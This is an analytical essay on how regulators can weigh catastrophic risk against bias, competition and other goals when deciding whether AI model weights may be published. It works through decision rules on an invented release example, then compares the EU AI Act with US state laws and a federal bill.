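Open and staged release are equally good when 10 − 1,010p = 8 − 408p, or when p is about 0.33%. Staged release and the closed model are equally good when p is about 2.2%. Open release is therefore best when p is below 0.33%, staged release when it is between 0.33% and 2.2%, and the closed model when it is above 2.2%.

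| Chance of large uplift | Open | Staged | Closed | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.99 | 7.59 | −0.05 | Open |
| 1% | −0.10 | 3.92 | −0.50 | Staged |
| 5% | −40.50 | −12.40 | −2.50 | Closed |

Even if the model has only a 1% chance of giving attackers substantial help, publishing it is a bad bet because the possible loss is a hundred times the possible gain.

Cost-benefit analysis applies the same reasoning to payoffs in money. It has been central to US federal rulemaking since 1981, and OIRA, a White House office, reviews the analysis behind every significant regulation, according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). The article adds that the method has a blind spot for disasters whose probability nobody can estimate with reasonable confidence.

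In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses cost-benefit analysis to model how much of its income a society should spend on lowering a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so sparing one person a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the country's annual output per person. Jones's central case assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a full year's national income would achieve half of that maximum reduction. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, even if nobody cares about future generations.

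The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. In Jones's model, it is worth spending something only if this product is greater than one:

effectiveness × years × value of the lives at stake

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's income would eliminate, and the last term is the expected loss of life from that risk, valued in years of income. In the central case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. When Jones ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of national income but was zero in a third of them.

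This is good evidence that a modest risk could justify a lot of spending on safety, but weak support for any particular sum. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future. Neither argument settles whether to restrict open weights. Jones treats the cost of safety as lost consumption, but restricting weights also deprives people of audits, cheaper services and control over their own data.

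### When the probabilities are guesses

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, doubts that anyone can estimate some of these risks. His paper *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) discusses situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

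Some economists reply that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they believe in. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. A regulator's decision similarly shows the odds it was willing to act on, which may be very different from the real ones.

One traditional response is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. In the example, this would give large uplift a 50% chance and make the closed model by far the best option, at −25 points against −196 for staged release and −495 for open release. But the result depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities. If she split small uplift into "none", "slight" and "moderate", the chance of large uplift would fall from a half to a quarter, even though she had learned nothing about the model.

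Break-even analysis is more useful, because it requires only a range. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds its cost. In the release decision, the regulator only needs to know whether the chance is below 0.33%, between 0.33% and 2.2%, or above 2.2%. If experts agree that it is between 3% and 20%, the closed model is best whatever the exact figure. If their range runs from 0.1% to 5%, any of the three options could be best, and the regulator needs either better evidence or a rule that works without probabilities.

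### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin is such a rule. The regulator compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes in the example are −1,000, −400 and −50, so the regulator would choose the closed model. The choice would be the same even if the chance of large uplift were one in a billion, because maximin does not use probabilities.

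A regulator using minimax regret calculates each option's regret, which is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff the regulator could have achieved if it had known the truth. The regulator chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if uplift is small | Regret if uplift is large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Staged release | 2 | 350 | 350 |
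| Closed model | 10 | 0 | 10 |

This rule also chooses the closed model whatever the chance of large uplift, but unlike maximin, it counts missed benefits. If the benefits of open and staged release were 40 times as large, at 400 and 320 points, keeping a harmless model closed would have a regret of 400. Minimax regret would then choose staged release, whose largest regret would still be 350. Maximin would choose the closed model however large the benefits were.

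The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, was reasonable only in special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner later used Rawls's conditions to defend a limited form of precaution. Sunstein recounts Gardiner's example of a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or earns you a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, taking the second is sensible. The choice meets all of Rawls's conditions because the probabilities are unknown, you give up little by taking the safer gamble, and the worst outcome of the other is intolerable. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

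Open weights may meet the first and last of Rawls's conditions, at least for biology. The hardest condition to meet is that little is lost by playing safe. Restricting a model that is only slightly better than existing open ones could plausibly meet it, since hospitals and auditors could keep using those, but a ban on all open weights is much less likely to. Sunstein similarly argues that eliminating every worst case from AI in general would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health and income.

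Maximin is also a poor rule for a government that faces many dangers at once. Sunstein imagines a society threatened by a long list of possible catastrophes with unknown odds, along with other serious harms that are up to 90% likely. Following maximin, the society could spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the likely harms. Biased hiring is one of the harms it would neglect, because biased hiring, though common, is never the worst possible outcome.

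In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2019) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive in four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating the worst case, because it is fairly likely or so bad that even a tiny chance of it matters. Maximin adds to cost-benefit analysis mainly in the other two, where the probabilities are unknown or where very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.

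### Risks created by reducing risks

Precaution can also create dangers. *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, distinguishes the target risk that a policy is meant to reduce from the countervailing risks it creates. Airbags, for example, protect adults in a crash but have killed some small children. An analyst should count both effects before calling the policy safe.

Keeping a model closed could also create risks of its own. Some users would switch to an untested foreign open model, and defenders might lack a tool they could run during an attack. Suppose these effects raised the closed model's loss under large uplift from 50 points to 300. Staged release would then remain better than the closed model until the chance of large uplift reached about 7.4%, instead of 2.2%. This threshold would rise because the regulator had changed its view of what people would do without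 the model, even though its view of the model itself was the same.

A strong version of the precautionary principle calls for regulation whenever an activity might cause harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power, for instance, avoids the risk of a meltdown but may lead a country to burn more coal.

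A costly rule can itself endanger people, because it leaves them with less money and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein discusses a limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives or more than 100. One estimate, which he reports without endorsing, is that every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death. By that estimate, the rule could have killed nearly 30 people a year.

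Maximin has the same weakness because its answer depends on which disasters the analyst lists. Suppose she adds a third scenario to the release decision, in which the whole economy relies on one closed model and attackers exploit a fault in it. In this scenario the closed model scores −500, staged release −100 and open release 0. The maximin choice is now staged release, whose worst outcome across all the scenarios is −400. The new scenario would change the answer even if it were extremely unlikely.

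This objection shows that precaution can't be a complete decision rule, but it doesn't undermine the case for taking extra care over some disasters. If one option risks a pandemic and another risks higher prices, a regulator need not treat them alike, because it can compare how bad the outcomes would be even if it cannot estimate their chances. The comparison is harder when both options could lead to catastrophe. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* lists advanced AI among the cases where one policy could reduce some global catastrophic risks and create others.

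### Risk thresholds

A regulator can also decide in advance how much risk is too much. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the annual risk that a plant kills a member of the public. It considers a risk above one in 10,000 unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

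*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how to apply this approach to AI. In the release decision, the regulator could use the two break-even points as limits, allowing open release if the chance of large uplift was below 0.33%, forbidding any release above 2.2%, and requiring staged release with extra precautions in between. The arithmetic is the same as before. But a developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model will be tempted to call almost any risk acceptable, which is harder if the limits were set before anyone knew the result.

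The developer still has an incentive to produce a low estimate. It could publish the weights at an estimate of 0.3% but not at 0.4%, and no current method can reliably tell the two apart. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, separate people could judge how much a model helps with each of five stages, from having the idea to releasing the material. This makes the result harder to manipulate, but not necessarily more accurate. If each of the five estimates is twice as high as it should be, multiplying them gives a result that is 32 times too high.

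For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommended that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push a model past that level, and base most decisions on tests of those abilities. Such tests are far more reliable than estimates of how many people a model will harm. Training computation is even easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of danger, so they would use it only to select models for closer examination.

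None of this determines where the limit should be. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues reviewed, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators often copied their limits from one another, and few appear to have weighed costs and benefits systematically. A limit also depends on how broadly the regulator defines the risk. The US space industry once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A regulator that set separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would similarly have to make each one stricter than a limit on their combined risk.

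Thresholds could also favour one regulatory goal by accident. Deaths are easy to count, so regulators may start with them. Koessler and colleagues warn against neglecting discrimination because it is harder to measure. If a law sets a numerical limit for catastrophe but only asks developers to "consider" bias, busy officials will probably enforce the limit.

### Scoring several criteria

Multi-criteria scoring keeps the goals separate for longer. The analyst scores each option on each goal, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then multiplies the scores by weights that reflect how much each goal matters. Here are invented scores for the same release decision:

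| Option | Bias auditing | Competition | Catastrophe avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Staged release | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Closed model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If w is the weight on avoiding catastrophe and the other two goals split the remaining weight equally, open release scores 1 − 0.9w, staged release 0.7 − 0.2w and the closed model 0.2 + 0.7w. Open release scores highest when w is below about 0.43, staged release when w is between about 0.43 and 0.56, and the closed model when w is above about 0.56.

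| Weight on catastrophe | Open | Staged | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Two officials could agree on every fact about the model and still reach opposite conclusions if one gives catastrophe a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.6. They cannot find out who is right by testing the model, because the weights express a political choice about which goal matters more.

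Equal weights can also favor one option, depending on how the goals are divided into criteria. If each of the three goals counts for a third of the total, open release scores higher. If the analyst instead splits catastrophe into biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, keeps the same scores, and weights all five criteria equally, catastrophe counts for 60% of the total and the closed model scores higher. An official who drafts the list of criteria can therefore decide the outcome without discussing weights.

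The scores also hide some of the uncertainty that affected the other methods. Whoever gave open release 0.1 for avoiding catastrophe had to guess how likely a disaster was and how bad it would be. The method is most useful for showing people what they disagree about, and it is most misleading when officials present the total as a finding.

It can also show where a better design would help. Suppose a law gave auditors supervised access to the closed model, raising its score for bias auditing from 0.2 to 0.6. The closed model would then score higher than both alternatives whenever w was above about 0.43, and staged release would never have the highest score outright. People who wanted more bias audits would have less reason to oppose people who feared catastrophe.

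In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) describe trade-offs like these as "deeply value-laden choices" that should be accountable to citizens. They propose separating the choice of goals from the technical work. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a limit on discrimination in hiring, and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The government would still make the main political decision, but it would also have to stop the regulators from competing for customers by being lenient.

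### Harms to dignity and equality

Critics of cost-benefit analysis have long objected that some harms have no price, as Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argued in *Priceless* (2004). Suppose a hiring model rejects 1,000 Black applicants who would otherwise have got interviews. An economist could estimate their lost wages, and the total might be small beside the expected cost of a pandemic. But the estimate would leave out the wrong of rejecting people because of their race. It would also be lower for people with lower wages, even though the injustice was the same.

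A 2011 executive order from President Obama let American agencies consider values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, including human dignity and fairness. This helps only if officials give those values weight, and they can easily overlook a written discussion of dignity when other effects are listed in dollars.

A stronger response is to set a minimum for each goal. Sunstein reports experiments in which most people, when choosing a rule for distributing income, wanted to maximise the average provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. In the release decision, a regulator could require a score of at least 0.5 on every goal and choose the best option that met this requirement. Open release would fail on catastrophe and the closed model would fail on bias auditing, leaving staged release. The regulator could then not choose an option with almost no bias audits, however much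 weight it gave to catastrophe.

The difficulty is deciding how high to set the minimums. If the regulator raised them to 0.6, all three options would fail, and it would have to find a new option, such as a closed model with good access for auditors and strong competitors, or admit that one of the minimums was negotiable. Minimums make most sense for rights that the law already treats as nearly absolute, such as the right not to be refused a job because of race. They are harder to defend for benefits that come in degrees, such as lower prices.

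### The value of keeping options open

So far the regulator has had to make a single, final decision. If it can wait and learn more, keeping a model closed has an extra advantage, because the developer can publish the weights later but can never take them back. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed a similar choice, whether to build on wild land. They showed that an irreversible decision is worth less than it appears when better information is on its way. This advantage of waiting is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action.

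In the release decision, suppose the chance of large uplift is 1%. If the regulator has to choose now, its best option is staged release, worth 3.92 points. But suppose it could keep the model closed for a few months while a perfect test showed whether uplift was large. If uplift was not large (a 99% chance), the regulator would publish the weights and gain 10 points. If it was large, the regulator would keep the model closed and lose 50. The average is 9.4 points. Waiting is therefore worth almost 5.5 points more than deciding now, minus whatever the model's honest users lose from the delay.

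Real tests make mistakes. The table assumes that the test never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a dangerous model.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Best decision if the model passes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Staged release now | 3.92 |
| 50% | Staged release | 5.67 |
| 80% | Open release | 7.50 |
| 100% | Open release | 9.40 |

Even a test that misses half of all dangerous models is worth waiting for if the delay does little harm. But a model that passes such a test still has a 0.5% chance of providing large uplift, so the regulator should not allow open release.

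The argument requires that people can learn without making the irreversible decision. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone built on the land. That assumption is partly true of AI. Laboratory trials and attacks on simulated networks can reveal a lot about a closed model, but much less about what millions of people would do with the weights. Keeping a model closed also produces no evidence unless someone pays for the tests, so a restriction meant to allow time for learning should come with a budget for testing.

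### Rules that change with the evidence

A regulator can build this kind of learning into the rule by specifying in advance what evidence would trigger a stricter or looser policy. In the example, the regulator could begin with a closed model, allow staged release if tests put the chance of large uplift below 2.2%, and allow open release if later tests put it below 0.33%.

Good triggers depend on things people can measure, such as whether a model completes a simulated attack or whether software makers have repaired a known set of flaws. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to inform its board or the regulator, or to pay for deeper tests by outsiders, rather than lead to an automatic ban. These milder responses suit unreliable estimates because a false alarm creates only some extra work.

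Review dates help regulators catch outdated rules. A restriction on one model loses most of its purpose once people can download an equivalent, which might happen within six months. If the restriction expired after six months unless renewed, the regulator would have to check whether it was still useful. If the regulator misses the date, expiry is the better default for most rules because it stops officials from keeping a useless rule through neglect. For a model that might help cause a pandemic, it is safer for the restriction to continue, since the regulator can lift it later but cannot undo a mistaken release.

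Medical regulators have for decades used adverse event reporting to collect evidence of harm after a product is in use. In 1998 the United States approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999, officials had received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. They recommended suspending the vaccine's use, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Researchers later estimated the risk at roughly one in 10,000, too low for the trials before approval to establish.

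A similar system could work well for many harms from AI, including bias. One rejected applicant cannot tell whether a hiring model is unfair, but a regulator that receives hundreds of complaints about the same model has good reason to investigate. It would also need to know how many people the model had assessed, because 200 complaints are more worrying among 1,000 applicants than among ten million. For open-weight models, the duty to report would have to fall on the companies that use them, since the developer cannot see how they are used. If the complaints were justified, a regulator could order an employer to stop using the model.

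Reporting fails when the first serious event is the catastrophe itself. Suppose a regulator thinks an open model is equally likely to be harmless or to add a 1% chance of a pandemic each year. Even if the model is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a pandemic (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). Ten such years should therefore lower the regulator's estimate that the model is dangerous only from 50% to about 47%, and the public would remain exposed to any danger during that time.

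Reports of near misses, such as a failed attempt to use a model in an attack, can help, but attackers rarely report their attempts. For this kind of harm, the triggers have to depend on what a model can do in tests before its release rather than on what people have already done with it. Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn". He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions. That is easier to accept for a six-month delay to one model than for a permanent ban, which every year would burden people who had nothing to do with the danger.

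## Ranking the goals by statute

A legislature ranks these goals indirectly, through the structure of its laws. It almost never states, for example, how much bias auditing it would give up to make a pandemic less likely. When it bans a use of AI, it puts one value above any benefit that use might bring. When it sets a trigger for legal duties, such as an amount of computing power, it decides who has those duties. When it grants an exemption, it leaves something unchecked for the sake of another goal. If it tells officials to balance interests case by case, it leaves the ranking to them.

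### Bans, high-risk uses and general-purpose models

The EU AI Act of 2024 does all of these things. It regulates certain uses of AI and, separately, the general-purpose models behind many of them.

| Category | What falls into it | Main duties | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Listed uses, such as reading employees' emotions | Do not sell or use the system | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
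| High-risk systems | Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, and safety components of some regulated products | Check data for bias, manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Models that can do a wide range of tasks | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
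| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models | Also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

For a large company, the maximum fine is whichever figure is higher. Fines are highest for violating the bans and equal for bias and catastrophic risk, since a company risks the same penalty for ignoring bias in a hiring tool as for ignoring the systemic risks of a leading model.

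The Act bans some uses of AI in schools and regulates others. Rangone explains in The Regulatory Review that a school may use software that adapts lessons to a pupil's results, but the Act classifies it as high-risk. Software that infers pupils' emotions is illegal except for medical and safety uses, even if it would help some pupils learn. Rangone notes that the ban blocks some pilot projects that schools elsewhere have explored.

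The Act's duties on bias apply to high-risk systems. A company that sells a tool for ranking CVs, for example, will have to examine its data for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but does not specify which of the competing measures of fairness to use or how large a gap between groups is tolerable. Companies will make that judgement first, with help from technical standards, and regulators may later disagree.

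A fixed list of uses is predictable but can leave gaps. Rangone warns that tools for drafting laws may escape scrutiny. The European Commission can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight areas the Act lists, such as employment and education.

### The exemption for open-source models

The Act is more lenient with open-source models because its drafters regarded publication as a form of transparency. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for the EU's AI Office or for companies that build on the model. A qualifying developer based outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there.

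The developer's two remaining duties are to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of its training data, which the weights alone may not reveal.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research, or that require companies with many users to negotiate separate terms. Some Chinese developers have recently adopted the second kind of licence, so they owe the EU full documentation even though people can download their models freely.

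The exemption also covers only the model itself. If a German company fine-tunes an exempt model to rank CVs, it has to meet all the high-risk duties, including the search for bias, whether it sells the tool or gives it away under an open-source licence. But the model's original developer did not have to write the documentation that would have helped the company.

The exemption from documentation ends when a model poses systemic risk. Outsiders can learn some of what the documents would contain by examining the weights, but publishing the weights doesn't make a model that can help with cyberattacks any less dangerous. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. The preamble says early notice is especially valuable for open-source models, because the rules may be harder to enforce after release.

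The threshold is a presumption that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation like this:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Active weights are the ones a model uses for each token, and in many large models they are only a fraction of the total. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active weights, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek used this model to build R1, which came close to the best closed models of early 2025. A threshold based on computation can therefore miss a capable model whose developer trained it efficiently.

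The presumption partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its test results or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not dangerous. Some sorting of this kind is necessary because open-weight models vary so much. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others.

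Even above the threshold, the Act lets developers publish weights, but they must assess and reduce the risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that will use the model, because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterward. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but such an order would come too late for weights that are already published.

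Someone who removes a model's safeguards may also have no obligations under these rules. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests uses far less.

### Proportionality and rights assessments

Where the Act neither bans a use nor simply allows it, officials and judges often have to apply proportionality. European courts use this test for laws and official decisions that limit fundamental rights, such as privacy or free expression. A court asks three questions in order:

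1. Can the measure achieve a legitimate aim?
2. Would a less restrictive measure achieve it equally well?
3. Is the burden excessive compared with the aim?

In 2014 the EU's highest court used the test to strike down a law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for up to two years. The court accepted that the records could help solve serious crimes, but ruled that the law went further than necessary because it covered people with no connection to crime and set few limits on who could see the data.

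Under the AI Act, police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority must first agree that the scan is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, police can start scanning without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. Parliament thus ranked privacy above ordinary policing and left judges or independent authorities to weigh privacy against the most serious threats.

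A ban on publishing a particular model's weights would face the same three questions. It would probably fail the first if people could already download an equivalent model, and the second if staged release would protect the public equally well. Cost-benefit analysis would accept a ban whose benefits exceeded its costs, but under proportionality the ban would still be unlawful if a milder rule worked as well. The test helps less with the third question, because it gives judges no scale for comparing a small chance of a pandemic with a certain loss of research.

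The Act also requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Suppose a city council wants software to rank applicants for social housing. It would have to describe:

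- how it will use the software
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the software is likely to affect
- what specific harm they might suffer
- how staff will oversee the software
- what the council will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The council would send the results to the regulator and put a summary in an EU database. These disclosures could reveal that nobody had considered, for example, how the software treats recent migrants with short rental histories. But the Act does not specify how much harm to migrants would be too much or require the council to get approval. It also exempts most private employers from the assessment, although hiring is one of the clearest cases of possible discrimination.

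### What the timetable ranks first

The EU originally planned to apply most high-risk duties from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Office has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Until December 2027, the EU can therefore fine a developer that neglects the systemic risks of its model, but nobody can use the AI Act to fine a company that sells a hiring tool without checking it for bias.

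The Code of Practice widens the difference by naming four risks that signatories must always assess for their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, though signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights more broadly.

The high-risk duties were delayed mainly for practical reasons, rather than to put catastrophe before bias. They depend on technical standards that were late and on national regulators that differ widely. According to Rangone, some countries chose telecommunications regulators and others chose data protection or consumer bodies, while the authorities in Italy, Spain and Ireland are under government influence. By contrast, the model duties affect a few large developers, and one office in Brussels enforces them. The delay also postpones safety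 rules for medical devices and critical infrastructure, which a legislature concerned only with disasters would have kept on schedule.

An applicant whom a biased tool rejects in 2027 can still sue under older discrimination law, but she will not have the records and tests that the AI Act would have required. She will be at this disadvantage even though the EU did not intend to rank her interests second.

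### Colorado's retreat from preventing discrimination

American states have mostly passed separate laws for separate goals. The table also includes the leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

| Law or bill | Main concern | Central duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Discrimination | Take reasonable care to prevent it | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about individuals | Tell people and offer them a review | Starts in January 2027 |
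| California SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Publish a safety plan and report incidents faster | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Also undergo independent audits | Passed in 2026 |
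| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophe | Publish a safety plan, undergo audits and obey emergency orders | Before Congress, with a rewrite under way |

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the 2024 law was due to take effect, so no court decided whether the state could impose such a duty.

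The replacement eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer, lender or landlord must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then ask to correct false data and to have a human reconsider the decision, but the company only has to provide the human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado's attorney general must write rules clarifying these rights by 1 January 2027.

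These rights help someone whom a lender rejected because of a wrong address, but they help much less in finding bias, because no single rejection can reveal it. The new law does not require anyone to compare how the software treats different groups. It requires developers to tell their customers about a system's "known limitations", but a developer that has never tested for bias has no known bias to disclose.

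Colorado still bans discrimination under older laws, but it has moved much of the work of discovering it from companies to the people they reject. The new statute helps those who sue, because companies must keep relevant records for three years and cannot use contracts to pass on liability for their own discrimination. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, normally after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature assumed that this would take an additional 0.4 of a full-time post and provided $46,190 for the first year.

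### Catastrophe laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 would have forbidden dangerous releases and required developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut down any copies of their models that they controlled. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill counted mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage as critical harm.

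Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a risky setting, and that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence of actual risk.

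Newsom's objection to size thresholds is sound for harms that come from a particular use, such as biased hiring. It is weaker for harms that only the most capable models can cause, and a year after vetoing SB 1047 he signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have required developers above the threshold to withhold a model that was too dangerous, while SB 53 requires them to publish their plans and report incidents.

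New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the law close to SB 53. It still gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory third-party audits.

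All three states defined which harms count as catastrophic, but not how much risk of those harms is too much. Each developer sets that level in its own safety plan. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its plan, but this offers little protection if the plan allows too much risk.

Separate laws also leave nobody responsible for conflicts between them. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they would need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The group has an interest in fewer state laws, but the conflict is real. A single act can at least set which duty comes first, as the EU's does by making an exception to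 privacy rules for bias testing.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, a question the state laws leave open. This requirement resembles Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private regulators. The safeguards would pass if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

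| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion in three years | Hire an organisation to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

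The benefit test would make the trade-off more explicit than any of the state laws do, but it would leave most of the ranking to the verification organisations, which would have to decide whether the benefits include open research and cheaper services, and how to compare those with deaths. A very useful model could also pass despite a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Some people would find that sensible, while others would want a limit on the risk however large the benefits.

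The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It counts a model's help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". This would write the moving baseline into law, because help that people could already get from a published model would no longer count.

If estimates of their training are right, the bill would also cover none of the Chinese open-weight models available by late October, although the largest exceed the EU's threshold. Commerce Department officials could raise the bill's threshold by rule, but the summary includes no power to lower it.

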